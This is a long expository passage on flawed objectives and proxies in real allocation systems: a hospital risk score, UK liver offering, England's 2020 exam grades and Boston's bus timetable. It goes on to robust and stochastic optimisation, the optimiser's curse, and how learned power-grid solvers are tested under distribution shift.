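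| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working towards a version for general use. The new target is also a proxy, and it probably still understates some people's needs, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on file.

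### Wrong horizon: five years of benefit from a new liver

A proxy can measure the right thing but over too short a period. On 20 March 2018, the UK transplant service, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), began offering livers donated after brain death through a national scheme, according to its *Liver transplantation report*. For each liver, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the adults on the waiting list and offers the liver to the person with the highest score.

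The British Liver Trust, a charity that worked with NHSBT on a review of the scheme, describes three aims NHSBT considered. Putting the sickest patients first keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but some of those patients will not live long after surgery. Putting those with the longest expected survival first gets the most years from each liver but leaves the sickest to wait. NHSBT chose the third aim, which is to rank patients by how much life a transplant would add. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* cites a simulation that compared all three with the existing system, in which each transplant unit allocated its own livers. Ranking by added life reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

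The score counts benefit only over the first five years. The invented figures below show what that can do.

| Patient | Years alive in the next five, without a transplant | Years alive in the next five, with one | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Aged 65 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 10 |

Both patients would probably survive most of the five years with a new liver, so the ranking depends mainly on how soon each would die without one. The older patient is frailer and comes first. The calculation does not include the 25 or more further years that the younger patient stands to gain.

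Seven patient charities raised this in a joint response to the review, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They explain that NHSBT used five years because it lacked longer-term data when it set the scheme up, and ask it to look further ahead now that more data exist. They also quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that the predicted benefit rises with age. Some older patients who were not ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. The charities are right to treat the weight on age as a separate problem from the horizon, because a longer horizon would not correct a model that overstated the effect of age within the first five years.

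According to the British Liver Trust, the service reasons that any such scheme has to predict survival with and without a transplant, and that these predictions are only a best guess based on past patients. A longer horizon makes the guess harder, because a 20-year forecast would have to rely on people who had their operations 20 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different, and so risks distribution shift. A longer horizon would also move livers from older patients to younger ones. A 65-year-old could reasonably object that a year of life is worth as much at 65 as at 30, so better data alone cannot settle how far ahead to count.

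The score also leaves out suffering. Some people need a transplant because of symptoms such as unbearable itching, which ruin their lives but don't put them at much risk of an early death. The scheme calls their conditions variant syndromes and ranks these patients by waiting time instead, because a measure of extra survival cannot help them. One of them told PSC Support that the itch made it almost impossible to sleep and impossible to work during a two-year wait. The charities want the scheme to consider every patient's quality of life while they wait.

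NHSBT has revised the score several times. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports "unexpected results" when its statisticians refitted the model to newer patients. They traced part of the problem to the year of registration they had chosen as a baseline, and the liver advisory group agreed to move it from the earliest year to the latest group, 2013 to 2016. Testing small changes is meant to expose that kind of sensitivity. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* dates the updated estimates to 4 October 2022. The service also adjusted the score to address an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer, and in April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

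The formal review finished in late 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2024 study that criticised the effect of age. Manas did not announce a decision on the five-year horizon.

### Wrong level: England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. According to the *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved in those exams. Ofqual also wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, so that a grade would keep its value.

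These two aims conflict even if every teacher is honest. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. A careful teacher predicts a B for all ten, because that is each student's most likely grade, but only about six would have got a B in an exam. Across the country, predicting each student's most likely grade in this way raises national results above what exams would have produced. If the regulator insists on six Bs and four Cs, and nobody can tell the ten students apart, the distribution will be correct, but an average of only 5.2 students will get the right grade, compared with six under the teacher's predictions.

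Ofqual tried to tell students apart by rank. Its *Equality impact assessment* (2020) describes how schools submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students within each grade. A statistical model then standardised the grades, drawing on each school's past results. In a simplified version, suppose 10% of a school's students usually get an A and nobody has ever got an A*. In a class of 20, the top two students get As. An exceptional student cannot get an A*, because no earlier student at the school did, and a third strong student gets a B however good their work is.

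Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of emails released under freedom of information, contains a warning sent before results day that the method would judge students on "their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". Its sender also objected that improving schools would get no credit for their recent progress.

Comparing groups would not have caught the fault. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the model changed teachers' grades by similar amounts for richer and poorer students overall, though it changed richer students' grades more at the top and poorer students' grades more at lower levels. A method can treat groups alike on average and still give many people in each group a grade that reflects their school more than their own performance. To find this, an auditor has to check individual results, for instance by running the model on an earlier year and counting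 how many students get the grade they earned.

Ofqual published its model on 13 August 2020 and within a week had to stop using it as the only basis for grades. Students instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). About two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result upgraded, according to Teaching Times' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*. The change gave up the steady national distribution of grades almost entirely. It protected that year's students from the model's errors but somewhat disadvantaged applicants from other years who had to compete with them.

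### Missing consent: Boston's school timetable

In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a competition to find a better way to plan bus routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin worked on the algorithm, which assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns a bus to each route. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the algorithm reduced the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and that the district used it again the following year.

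Much larger savings are possible if the schools open at different times. Suppose three schools need ten buses each, and a bus takes an hour to finish one school's run and start the next. The district needs 30 buses if all three schools open at 8:30, but only ten if they open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Teenagers tend to fall asleep late, so there is a medical case for giving the high school the 9:30 start, which leaves 7:30 to a primary school. This needs no extra buses and lets the teenagers sleep longer, but parents at the primary school have to get small children out before dawn in winter and find childcare for the early afternoon.

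Boston's plan made exchanges of this kind across the city, starting many high schools later and many primary schools earlier. The school committee approved it in December 2017. Parents protested and the district shelved the new start times, although K-12 Dive reports that the MIT team went on improving the bus routes. Bertsimas later said of the parents, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." In other districts that tried to change their hours, parents objected to the effect on after-school activities, transport and meals.

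One explanation is that the objective function was incomplete. If it had included childcare and parents' working hours, the optimiser might have found a timetable that families could accept. But a complete formula would probably not have removed the whole objection. A parent can agree that a plan is best for the city and still ask who decided that their family should be worse off for it. Many parents could see the big picture and did not accept their place in it, which Bertsimas's remark overlooks by treating the problem as one of perspective.

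Nobody had consented to the old timetable either, and it also had losers, including teenagers who had to be at their desks too early and had got used to it. That is a good argument for changing the hours, but a weak one for changing so many at once, since families had arranged their jobs and childcare around the old times. The planners could have added a penalty to the objective for each school whose start moved by more than half an hour, then shown the public how many buses each level of disruption would save. Better routes met less resistance because they required people to change much less.

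### Would human judgement do better?

A serious reply to the four cases is that people can inspect a written formula and change it if it is wrong, while a doctor or an official may have the same bias for a whole career without leaving anything to check. The hospital data allow a direct test of this reply.

Doctors at the hospital could correct the software's choices. They received background information on patients in the top 45% of scores and a prompt to consider them for the programme. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Giving the places to those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%. Changing the formula would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors'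 discretion did, though administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

The researchers could show this only because they had the software's inputs and objective. Most commercial algorithms are proprietary, and a hospital that buys one may know no more about how it works than about a doctor's private prejudices. A biased product also repeats the same error wherever it is used, whereas a biased doctor affects only their own patients.

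The UK uses both methods to allocate livers. The national formula covers about half of donated livers. The rest come from donors whose hearts had stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets them. Attia and colleagues could work out how the formula treats age because it gives the same answer to the same inputs. Nobody can test the judgement of seven teams of doctors on invented patients in the same way. Still, PSC Support and the other charities complain that the formula's weights are unclear and ask for peer review of the calculation. NHSBT has also been slow to correct the formula. It knew in 2018 that its data stopped at five years, and nearly eight years later it was only beginning to implement the results of a review.

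In England, teachers' judgement replaced the formula. Ofqual's later evaluation, as reported by Teaching Times, found that teachers' grades were on average about half a grade above those of earlier years, but that most of the links between grades and features such as subject and school stayed stable. This suggests that teachers were generous but did not introduce large new biases. Critics had spotted the formula's main weakness before the results, but only because Ofqual had said in general terms that it would use each school's past results. Ofqual did not publish the full model until the day students received their A-level grades, too late for outsiders to test it first.

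Checking the Boston timetable for errors could not have saved it, because the parents were not complaining about a mistake. The formula did make it possible to see their losses at each school, which is rarely possible with a timetable built up from decades of small decisions. The district could also have used it to calculate the cost of keeping every primary school from opening before eight. That figure would have been most useful before the vote, when families could still have said whether the buses needed were worth paying for.

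## Planning when the inputs are uncertain

Even when everyone accepts the objective, the plan can be bad because the optimiser works from estimates. Demand is a forecast, the capacity of a power line depends on the weather, and an ambulance's journey time is an average of past journeys. The software treats these estimates as exact. Since the optimal plan usually runs right up to several limits, a small error in one estimate can make the plan exceed one of them.

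### How small errors break an optimal plan

The $9,000 plan for the city fills both lines to their estimated limit of 100 MW. If a line's true limit on the day is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below the estimate, the plan overloads that line half the time. A plan with ten such binding constraints, whose errors are independent, has a 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, chance of satisfying them all.

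A little slack makes overloads much less likely. If the error in a line's limit follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 MW, sending 96 MW down the line instead of 100 MW cuts the chance of an overload from 50% to 2.3%. For ten such lines, the chance of at least one overload falls from 99.9% to 21%.

These odds don't account for the size of the violation, and a line that runs 1 MW over its limit for ten minutes may only get a little warmer. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) measured how large the violations can be, using 90 linear programs (optimisation problems whose costs and limits are all linear) from NETLIB, a public library of problems for testing solvers.

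Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) describe the procedure in *Robust optimization*. They solved each problem with a commercial solver, then judged which of its coefficients were probably measurements. A coefficient such as −8.598819 in an inequality looks like a measurement, so they treated it as uncertain. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original solution still satisfied the constraints.

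In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's limit (its right-hand side). Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) report in *Robust Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in the worst case, PILOT4.

One constraint in PILOT4, which requires a long sum to be at least 23.4, shows how this can happen. In the optimal solution, one exact term contributes about 104,958 and several uncertain terms subtract about 104,935, leaving exactly the required 23.4. An error of 0.1% in the uncertain terms can shift the total by 105, or 450% of the required amount. (The 2002 paper attributes the 450% to errors of 0.01%, but the arithmetic fits the 0.1% in the book.) When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated the constraint half the time, as one would expect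 of any binding constraint, and by more than 150% in 18% of cases.

The percentages are large partly because they compare the violation with a small difference between two large numbers. Whether a shortfall of 105 matters depends on what the constraint represents. The other 77 solutions stayed below the 50% mark, so the test does not show that every optimal plan is fragile. A planner cannot tell which plans are fragile from their cost, but can easily check by changing the inputs slightly and testing the constraints again.

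The researchers then computed robust solutions, which stay within the limits for every error up to a stated size. Protecting against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem. This is probably because large linear programs often have many solutions with almost the same objective value, and some of them lie further from the limits.

The loss in the objective that a planner accepts for this protection is called the price of robustness, and it is not always so small. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 paper includes an antenna built from 40 rings, for which the optimiser chooses amplifier settings that keep stray signals low. The best design had a predicted stray signal of 0.018, on a scale where the main signal is about 1. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the settings, the stray signal was between 97 and 536, which makes the antenna useless. A robust design had a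 predicted stray signal of 0.065 and stayed very close to that under the same errors. Its predicted figure is more than three times worse, but nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018.

In the city, keeping the oil plant hot adds $1,000, or 11%, to a $9,000 plan because no cheaper source of reserve can reach customers.

### The optimiser's curse

Errors in the objective cause a different problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if a planner always picks the option with the highest estimated value, the result will on average be worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good, because its estimate is too high, or both.

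Suppose the county compares ten equally good sites for an ambulance station, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54, so the site with the highest estimate will, on average, deliver 1.54 less than estimated. With three sites the average shortfall is 0.85, and with 30 it is about 2.

The effect shrinks when the options actually differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures for three options, with errors of the same size as before.

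| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A simulation error led the original paper to report a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. The curse is considerably more persistent in the corrected figures.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate may be sound. The mistake is to believe that estimate and, for example, build a budget on it. The choice can also go wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the least reliable ones are the most likely to be far too high.

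The remedy is a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the planner already knew about options of that kind. When both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the formula is

corrected value = m + v/(v + e) × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value of such options, v is the variance of their true values, and e is the variance of the estimate's error. A larger e moves the corrected estimate closer to m.

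Suppose schemes for cutting a grid's costs save $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. Scheme A is estimated to save $4 million, but the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of $2 million. The fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the corrected value is 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 1), or $1.6 million. Scheme B is estimated to save $3 million, and the error has a standard deviation of $0.5 million. Its fraction is 0.8 and its corrected value is 1 + 0.8 × (3 − 1), or $2.6 million, so B is the better choice. For the ten equally good sites, v is zero, and the formula gives all ten the same value.

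If m and v are right, the correction removes the disappointment on average, but they are hard to find. The 2026 post describes two solutions. Hierarchical Bayes estimates m and v from the whole set of options. The parametric bootstrap simulates the choice many times with artificial errors to see how far the winner is typically overrated. Neither helps much with a new kind of project that has few comparable cases.

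The curse also makes binding constraints more dangerous, because an optimiser that searches for spare capacity tends to find it where the estimates are too high. Suppose ten power lines have the same true capacity, the errors in their estimated capacities are independent, and the optimiser loads the line with the highest estimate up to that estimate. It will overload the line unless all ten estimates were too low, so the chance of an overload is 99.9%. The earlier figure of 50% applied to a line the planner had chosen in advance.

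### Four ways to plan for uncertainty

Suppose the city's operator must decide tonight whether to keep the oil plant hot for tomorrow's peak hour. Demand will be 300 MW on a normal day and 340 MW if a heatwave arrives. The table gives the cost of that hour, counting each undelivered megawatt-hour as $5,000.

| Decision tonight | Normal day | Heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| Let the oil plant go cold | $9,000 | $110,000 |
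| Keep it hot | $10,000 | $12,800 |

Stochastic programming chooses the plan with the lowest average cost, weighting each outcome by its probability. If the chance of a heatwave is 3%, leaving the plant cold costs $12,030 on average and keeping it hot costs $10,084, so the operator keeps it hot. That remains the better choice whenever the chance is above about 1%. A mistake in either the probabilities or the costs can change the decision. For instance, if the cost assigned to undelivered power is too low, the operator could leave the plant cold when it should be hot.

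A chance constraint requires the plan to respect the limits with at least a stated probability. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a shortfall, a 3% chance of a heatwave is tolerable, and the optimiser lets the plant go cold to save $1,000. If the operator accepts only 1%, the plant must stay hot. Nobody has to put a price on lost power, but the constraint doesn't account for how bad a failure would be, so a shortfall of 200 MW counts the same as one of 20 MW.

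Robust optimisation needs no probabilities and chooses a plan that stays feasible for every input within a stated range. If the range for demand is 300 to 340 MW, the plant stays hot even if a heatwave happens only once in a thousand years. If the range extends to 430 MW, no plan qualifies, because all the sources together can deliver only 420 MW. Liers, Schewe and Thürauf (2020) warn that a very large range can produce overprotected and expensive plans.

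Distributionally robust optimisation is for planners who have some idea of the probabilities but don't trust a single figure. It selects the plan that does best under the least favourable probabilities in a stated set. If the operator believes the chance of a heatwave is between 0.2% and 3%, the plan is based on 3% and the plant stays hot. If the upper end is 0.8%, a cold plant costs at most $9,808 on average and a hot one $10,022, so the plant can go cold. When the set contains every distribution over the range, the method is the same as ordinary robust optimisation.

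Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that probabilities are a good basis for a plan only when the uncertain quantity is really random, the planner knows its distribution reasonably well, and the people affected accept a guarantee about averages. A call centre that serves thousands of people a day meets all three conditions. A pension fund may not satisfy its customers even with a perfect model of the stock market, because each customer retires only once. The coefficients in PILOT4 probably fail the first condition, since each has one true value that somebody measured imperfectly.

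They also point out that estimating the joint distribution of many quantities can take an unrealistic number of observations, and that chance constraints are often very hard to compute. A robust linear program, by contrast, remains a linear program if linear constraints define the range of the uncertain inputs.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski helped to develop robust optimisation, so it is unsurprising that they emphasise it, but they describe it as complementary to planning with probabilities. The argument for using probabilities is that ignoring them wastes information. A grid operator with fifty summers of records knows that 340 MW is much more likely than 400 MW, but a robust plan for the whole range treats the two alike. The records can still mislead if summers are getting hotter, which is a distribution shift. A sensible compromise is to use the records to choose the range, then add a margin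 for what they may have missed.

The basic form of robust optimisation also assumes that the planner fixes every decision before learning the true inputs. That is impossible in the city, because supply has to equal demand exactly and no fixed set of outputs can add up to both 300 and 340 MW. Two-stage methods solve this by separating decisions that must be made tonight, such as keeping the plant hot, from those that can wait until demand is known. *PyROS* (Sherman, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for such problems, including those with uncertain equality constraints. Its cutting-set method plans for a few cases, searches the range for a case that breaks the plan, adds that case and plans again, until it finds no more.

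### How much protection to buy

Full robustness is expensive when a plan depends on many uncertain numbers, because it guards against all of them taking their worst values at once. Suppose a grid relies on 100 wind farms. Each is forecast to produce 10 MW and will produce between 8 and 12 MW. A fully robust plan needs 200 MW of reserve in case every farm produces only 8 MW.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed an adjustable alternative in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The planner chooses a protection level, G, and the plan must still work if any G of the n uncertain numbers take their worst values at once and the rest match their estimates. With G = 30, the grid needs 60 MW of reserve, enough to cover a 2 MW shortfall at each of any 30 farms.

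More than 30 farms can fall short at once, but others will usually exceed their forecasts. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance that the total shortfall exceeds the reserve is at most

exp(−G²/2n) = exp(−900/200) = exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%

The bound has to hold for every symmetric distribution within the range, so the true chance is usually lower. Even if every farm always misses its forecast by the full 2 MW, up or down with equal probability, the chance is only about 0.1%.

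As n grows, the same protection requires a reserve for a smaller share of the farms, because independent errors partly cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of n, while the worst case grows with n. For 10,000 farms, G = 300 gives the same 1.1%, so the reserve has to cover only 3% of the farms at their worst, compared with 30% before. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reach a similar result by setting the margin at a chosen number of standard deviations of the total error. With normal errors and a margin of three standard deviations, their formula also gives 1.1%.

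The guarantee depends on the farms' forecast errors being independent, but wind farms in one region share the same weather. In the extreme case, all 100 farms have the same error on any given day, and it is equally likely to take any value from −2 to +2 MW. The 60 MW reserve then runs out whenever each farm falls more than 0.6 MW short, which happens on 35% of days. Reducing that to 1.1% would take a reserve of about 196 MW, close to the worst-case shortfall of 200 MW. This is an example of common-cause failure, and the same reasoning applies to the spare minutes in an airline timetable when one snowstorm delays every flight.

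The symmetry of the forecast errors also matters. If the forecasting model is biased and the farms produce 9 MW each on average, the expected shortfall is 100 MW and the reserve will run out most days. Each farm can still be within its range of 8 to 12 MW, so checking the range alone would not reveal the bias.

Planners can allow for shared errors if they know about them. One way is to treat regional wind speed as the uncertain input and calculate its effect on every farm. Another is to use the covariances between the errors, which measure how far they move together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's version with standard deviations includes these covariances, but they recommend it only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and extreme values are very rare. Covariances estimated from ordinary days can also be too low for a storm, when the reserve matters most.

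### Measuring the distance to failure

All these methods start with a description of what might go wrong. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) instead look for the smallest change in demand that leaves a grid with no workable dispatch, given the power stations already running. DC-OPF is a simplified, linear version of optimal power flow that many grid operators use.

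With the oil plant cold, 320 MW can reach the city's customers, so if the forecast is 300 MW, the system fails when demand exceeds the forecast by more than 20 MW. Keeping the plant hot raises that margin to 120 MW.

In a real network, demand changes in many places at once. Chevalier and Wheeler measure the size of a change by squaring the change at each place and adding the squares. If the city has four districts, a 20 MW rise in one gives 400, while a 5 MW rise in all four gives 100. The smallest dangerous change therefore tends to be a set of small changes across the network. On a test grid with 57 nodes (the points where lines, power stations and customers connect), it consisted of very slight increases in some places and decreases in others. An operator watching only total demand could miss it, because moving demand between places can overload a line even if the total stays the same.

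The method narrows down the distance from above and below. To show that a change in demand is too large, it looks for a contradiction among the constraints. Hydro can supply at most 200 MW and gas at most 120 MW, so together they supply at most 320 MW, which contradicts a demand of 321 MW. By Farkas' lemma, such a contradiction exists whenever a linear problem has no feasible plan. The software searches for a change in demand and its contradiction together, and any pair it finds gives an upper limit on the distance.

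Proving that no smaller change would do is much harder. On a 14-node grid, a leading commercial solver found the correct answer within an hour but still could not prove that the distance was greater than zero.

To get a lower limit on the distance, Chevalier and Wheeler look for a simple rule that adjusts the generators in proportion to each change in demand. In the city, the rule could be that gas starts at 100 MW and covers every change. This works for any increase up to 20 MW, so the distance is at least 20 MW. The contradiction shows that it cannot be more, so the distance is exactly 20 MW. Operators never have to follow the rule, because it is only used to prove that a workable dispatch exists.

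On six of seven test grids, the upper and lower limits agreed to within 1% in less than a second. On the largest, which has 118 nodes, a gap remained after 30 minutes. The smallest dangerous change found had a squared size of 0.580, but the best rule guaranteed safety only up to 0.409, which the solver proved is the most any rule of this type can guarantee. Chevalier and Wheeler need an extra assumption to prove that the two limits always meet, so more computing time might not close the gap.

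The approach is still far from ready for use in a control room. It will not scale well to networks with thousands of nodes, and its simplified equations omit voltage problems, which can also cause a grid to fail. It also lets running generators change to any output within their limits, ignoring how long the change takes. If the city's gas plant can add only 10 MW before the lines overload, the real distance is 10 MW, not 20.

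Distance also doesn't measure probability. The tests counted a megawatt of change equally everywhere, although demand is much harder to predict in some places than in others. Chevalier and Wheeler suggest giving each megawatt less weight where demand varies more. The search would then favour the changes most likely to happen, and the distance would be a better measure of risk. The weights would have to be based on past forecast errors, which for the city come from ten mild summers.

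## Testing learned forecasts and solvers under new conditions

Records from ten mild summers are a poor guide to a heatwave, however carefully a planner analyses them. Anyone who relies on a model trained on such records needs to test it under conditions the records don't include. The test they need depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A forecasting model turns inputs x, such as temperature, hour and day of the week, into a prediction of an outcome y, such as electricity demand. The probability of meeting a particular pair of input and outcome is

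P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how often the input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely the outcome is once the input is known.

In a covariate shift, only P(x) changes. Suppose the city's residents respond to 38°C as they always would have, but the forecasting model's training data includes no day above 30°C, so the model has to extrapolate. The old records are still correct, and the remedy is to add records of hot days, perhaps from a warmer city with similar buildings.

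Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the distribution of outcomes for given inputs. During the lockdowns of spring 2020, offices, shops and factories closed, electricity demand fell by a fifth or more in several countries, and weekday demand began to resemble Sunday demand. A forecasting model that received ordinary inputs, such as a cool Tuesday in April, would predict the demand of an ordinary Tuesday. Checking for unusual inputs would not have caught the problem, because the inputs did not include stay-at-home orders. Forecasters needed recent data rather than more old data, but a model that adapts to lockdown demand within days will predict too little demand when offices reopen.

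A system's own decisions can also cause the shift. Suppose weekly demand for a product is equally likely to be 80 or 120 units, and software sets a shop's weekly stock each quarter at the previous quarter's average weekly sales. The shop starts with 100 units a week. It sells 80 in weak weeks and sells out at 100 in strong ones, so average sales are 90. The next quarter it stocks 90 and the average falls to 85, then to 82.5, and so on towards 80. Demand hasn't changed, but each update moves the forecast further below the true average of 100 because the software uses only sales and misses unmet demand.

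### A benchmark for learned grid solvers

The results of earlier studies of learned solvers were hard to compare because the studies used different grids, data and measures. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 11 methods for the linear DC version of optimal power flow and 12 for the full AC version, using grids with 30, 118 and 300 nodes. For each grid, the researchers varied demand at random, solved the resulting cases with a conventional solver and kept only those with a feasible solution. Each method had 10,000 cases for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

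The methods belong to three families. Data-driven methods, from linear regression to neural networks, learn to copy the solver's answers. Physics-informed methods build the grid's limits or the conditions for an optimal solution into the training, for example as penalties. Hybrid methods make a learned prediction, then adjust or complete it with a further calculation.

The benchmark scores each method on four things:

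- Prediction error is the average mistake in generator outputs, as a percentage of average output.
- Constraint violation takes the worst breach of each type of limit in each case and averages it over all cases.
- The cost gap compares the cost of the plan with the cost of the solver's plan.
- Computing time covers the whole calculation, including any correction.

On the 118-node grid, the researchers also tested the trained models under two new conditions without retraining them. The first raised the standard deviation of the random changes in demand from 12% to 25% and kept the operating limits the same. The second used a standard heavy-load version of the grid, with more demand, congested lines and different limits. The table shows five of the AC methods.

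| Method | Error, ordinary conditions | Error, wider demand | Error, heavy load | Average overload of the worst line, heavy load | Time per case, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.518% | 1.917% | 100.550% | 338% | 20 ms |
| Neural network | 0.306% | 1.549% | 87.063% | 124% | 13 ms |
| Neural network trained with penalties | 1.088% | 1.919% | 69.080% | 257% | 13 ms |
| Neural network with a correction for reactive power | 0.272% | 0.980% | 77.627% | 181% | 25 ms |
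| Neural network followed by a full solver | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% | 600 ms |

A wider range of demand did moderate damage. The plain neural network's error grew fivefold but stayed below 2%. Under heavy load, its plans were unusable. In these calculations, one generator makes up any difference between supply and demand, and the plans appeared to cost 26% less than the solver's because they pushed that generator far outside its limits.

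The heavy-load test raises demand, which is a covariate shift, but it also changes the limits, so the best plan for a given demand changes too. The plain network receives only demand as an input, so it cannot detect the new limits. Penalties during training don't help, because they are based on the old limits. The methods that stayed feasible received the new limits before making their corrections, and Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of these methods' advantage. The experiment cannot show how much of the 87% comes from heavier demand and how much from the new limits.

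### Why a good cost can hide an unworkable plan

The city's cheapest plan takes 200 MW from hydro and 100 MW from gas, for $9,000. Suppose a neural network outputs 202 and 98 MW for one hour, then 198 and 102 MW for the next. The two hours cost $8,940 and $9,060, so the average cost gap is zero. But both lines are already full under the cheapest plan, and in the first hour they carry 1% more than their limit.

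The total cost also doesn't show where the power flows. If two plants have similar costs, moving output from one to the other hardly changes the total but can overload a line. On the 300-node DC grid, linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost on average but broke network limits.

More training data improved the neural network's accuracy more than the feasibility of its solutions. As the number of training examples for the 118-node AC problem rose from 1,000 to 35,000, the network's prediction error fell by 83%. Its breaches of the limits on reactive power (power that moves back and forth between source and load without doing useful work) fell by only 43%.

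The two methods that kept violations low under heavy load both impose the constraints after the network makes its prediction. The DC method looks for the feasible plan closest to the prediction. In the city, it would turn 202 and 98 MW into 200 and 100 MW. Under heavy load, it took 7 milliseconds per case, and its plans cost 3.8% more than the optimum.

The AC method checks the neural network's plan and runs a full solver if the plan breaks a limit. Even under ordinary conditions, the plan failed this check in every test case on every grid. On the 118-node grid, the method took 564 milliseconds per case, while the benchmark's reference solver took 433 on its own, so the neural network saved no time. On the 300-node grid, the method took 1.6 seconds compared with the reference solver's 14, but the recovery failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

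The reactive power correction in the table was much quicker, but it addresses only one type of limit. Under heavy load, lines and generators still far exceeded their limits.

### Correcting a plan without solving the whole problem again

A power-flow calculation works out the voltages and line flows that result from given generator settings, and it takes less computation than a full optimisation. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, used it to repair plans produced by a learned model. Their method runs a power flow on the proposed settings and measures how far the result exceeds each limit. It then calculates which change in the settings would reduce the excess fastest, makes that change and runs the power flow again, up to 40 times.

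They tried it on three learned solvers. DeepOPF predicts some of the settings and calculates the rest, PINN learns from the physical equations as well as from examples, and FSNet already searches for a feasible plan each time it runs. All three had been trained only on ordinary conditions for a 14-node grid. The table gives the share of 1,000 cases in which the plan stayed within every limit.

| Conditions | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet | Each solver after correction |
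|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Demand moved between places | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |

DeepOPF and PINN failed in every light-load case. FSNet did well without help, which supports the benchmark's finding that correction at the time of use matters more than physics in the training.

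The corrected solvers took 64 to 70 milliseconds per case, compared with 220 for a conventional solver. Although the correction does not account for cost, the corrected plans cost only 1% to 10% more than the best plan from five conventional runs with different starting points. The plan from a single conventional run cost 13% more than the best of five. The results are encouraging, but they come from one very small grid and four constructed shifts. The method also isn't guaranteed to find a feasible plan before it runs out of attempts.

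### When the grid itself changes

Repairs and faults take lines and power stations out of service, so a learned solver also has to cope with new grid layouts. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) built *PF∆*, a collection of 859,800 solved power-flow cases, including grids with one or two components missing. They tested three graph neural networks, which represent the grid as connected points and so can account for its layout. On the 118-node grid, networks trained only on the intact layout generally did poorly after an outage. Training on single outages improved their results for double outages too. The variety of layouts in the training data seemed to matter more than the number of cases.

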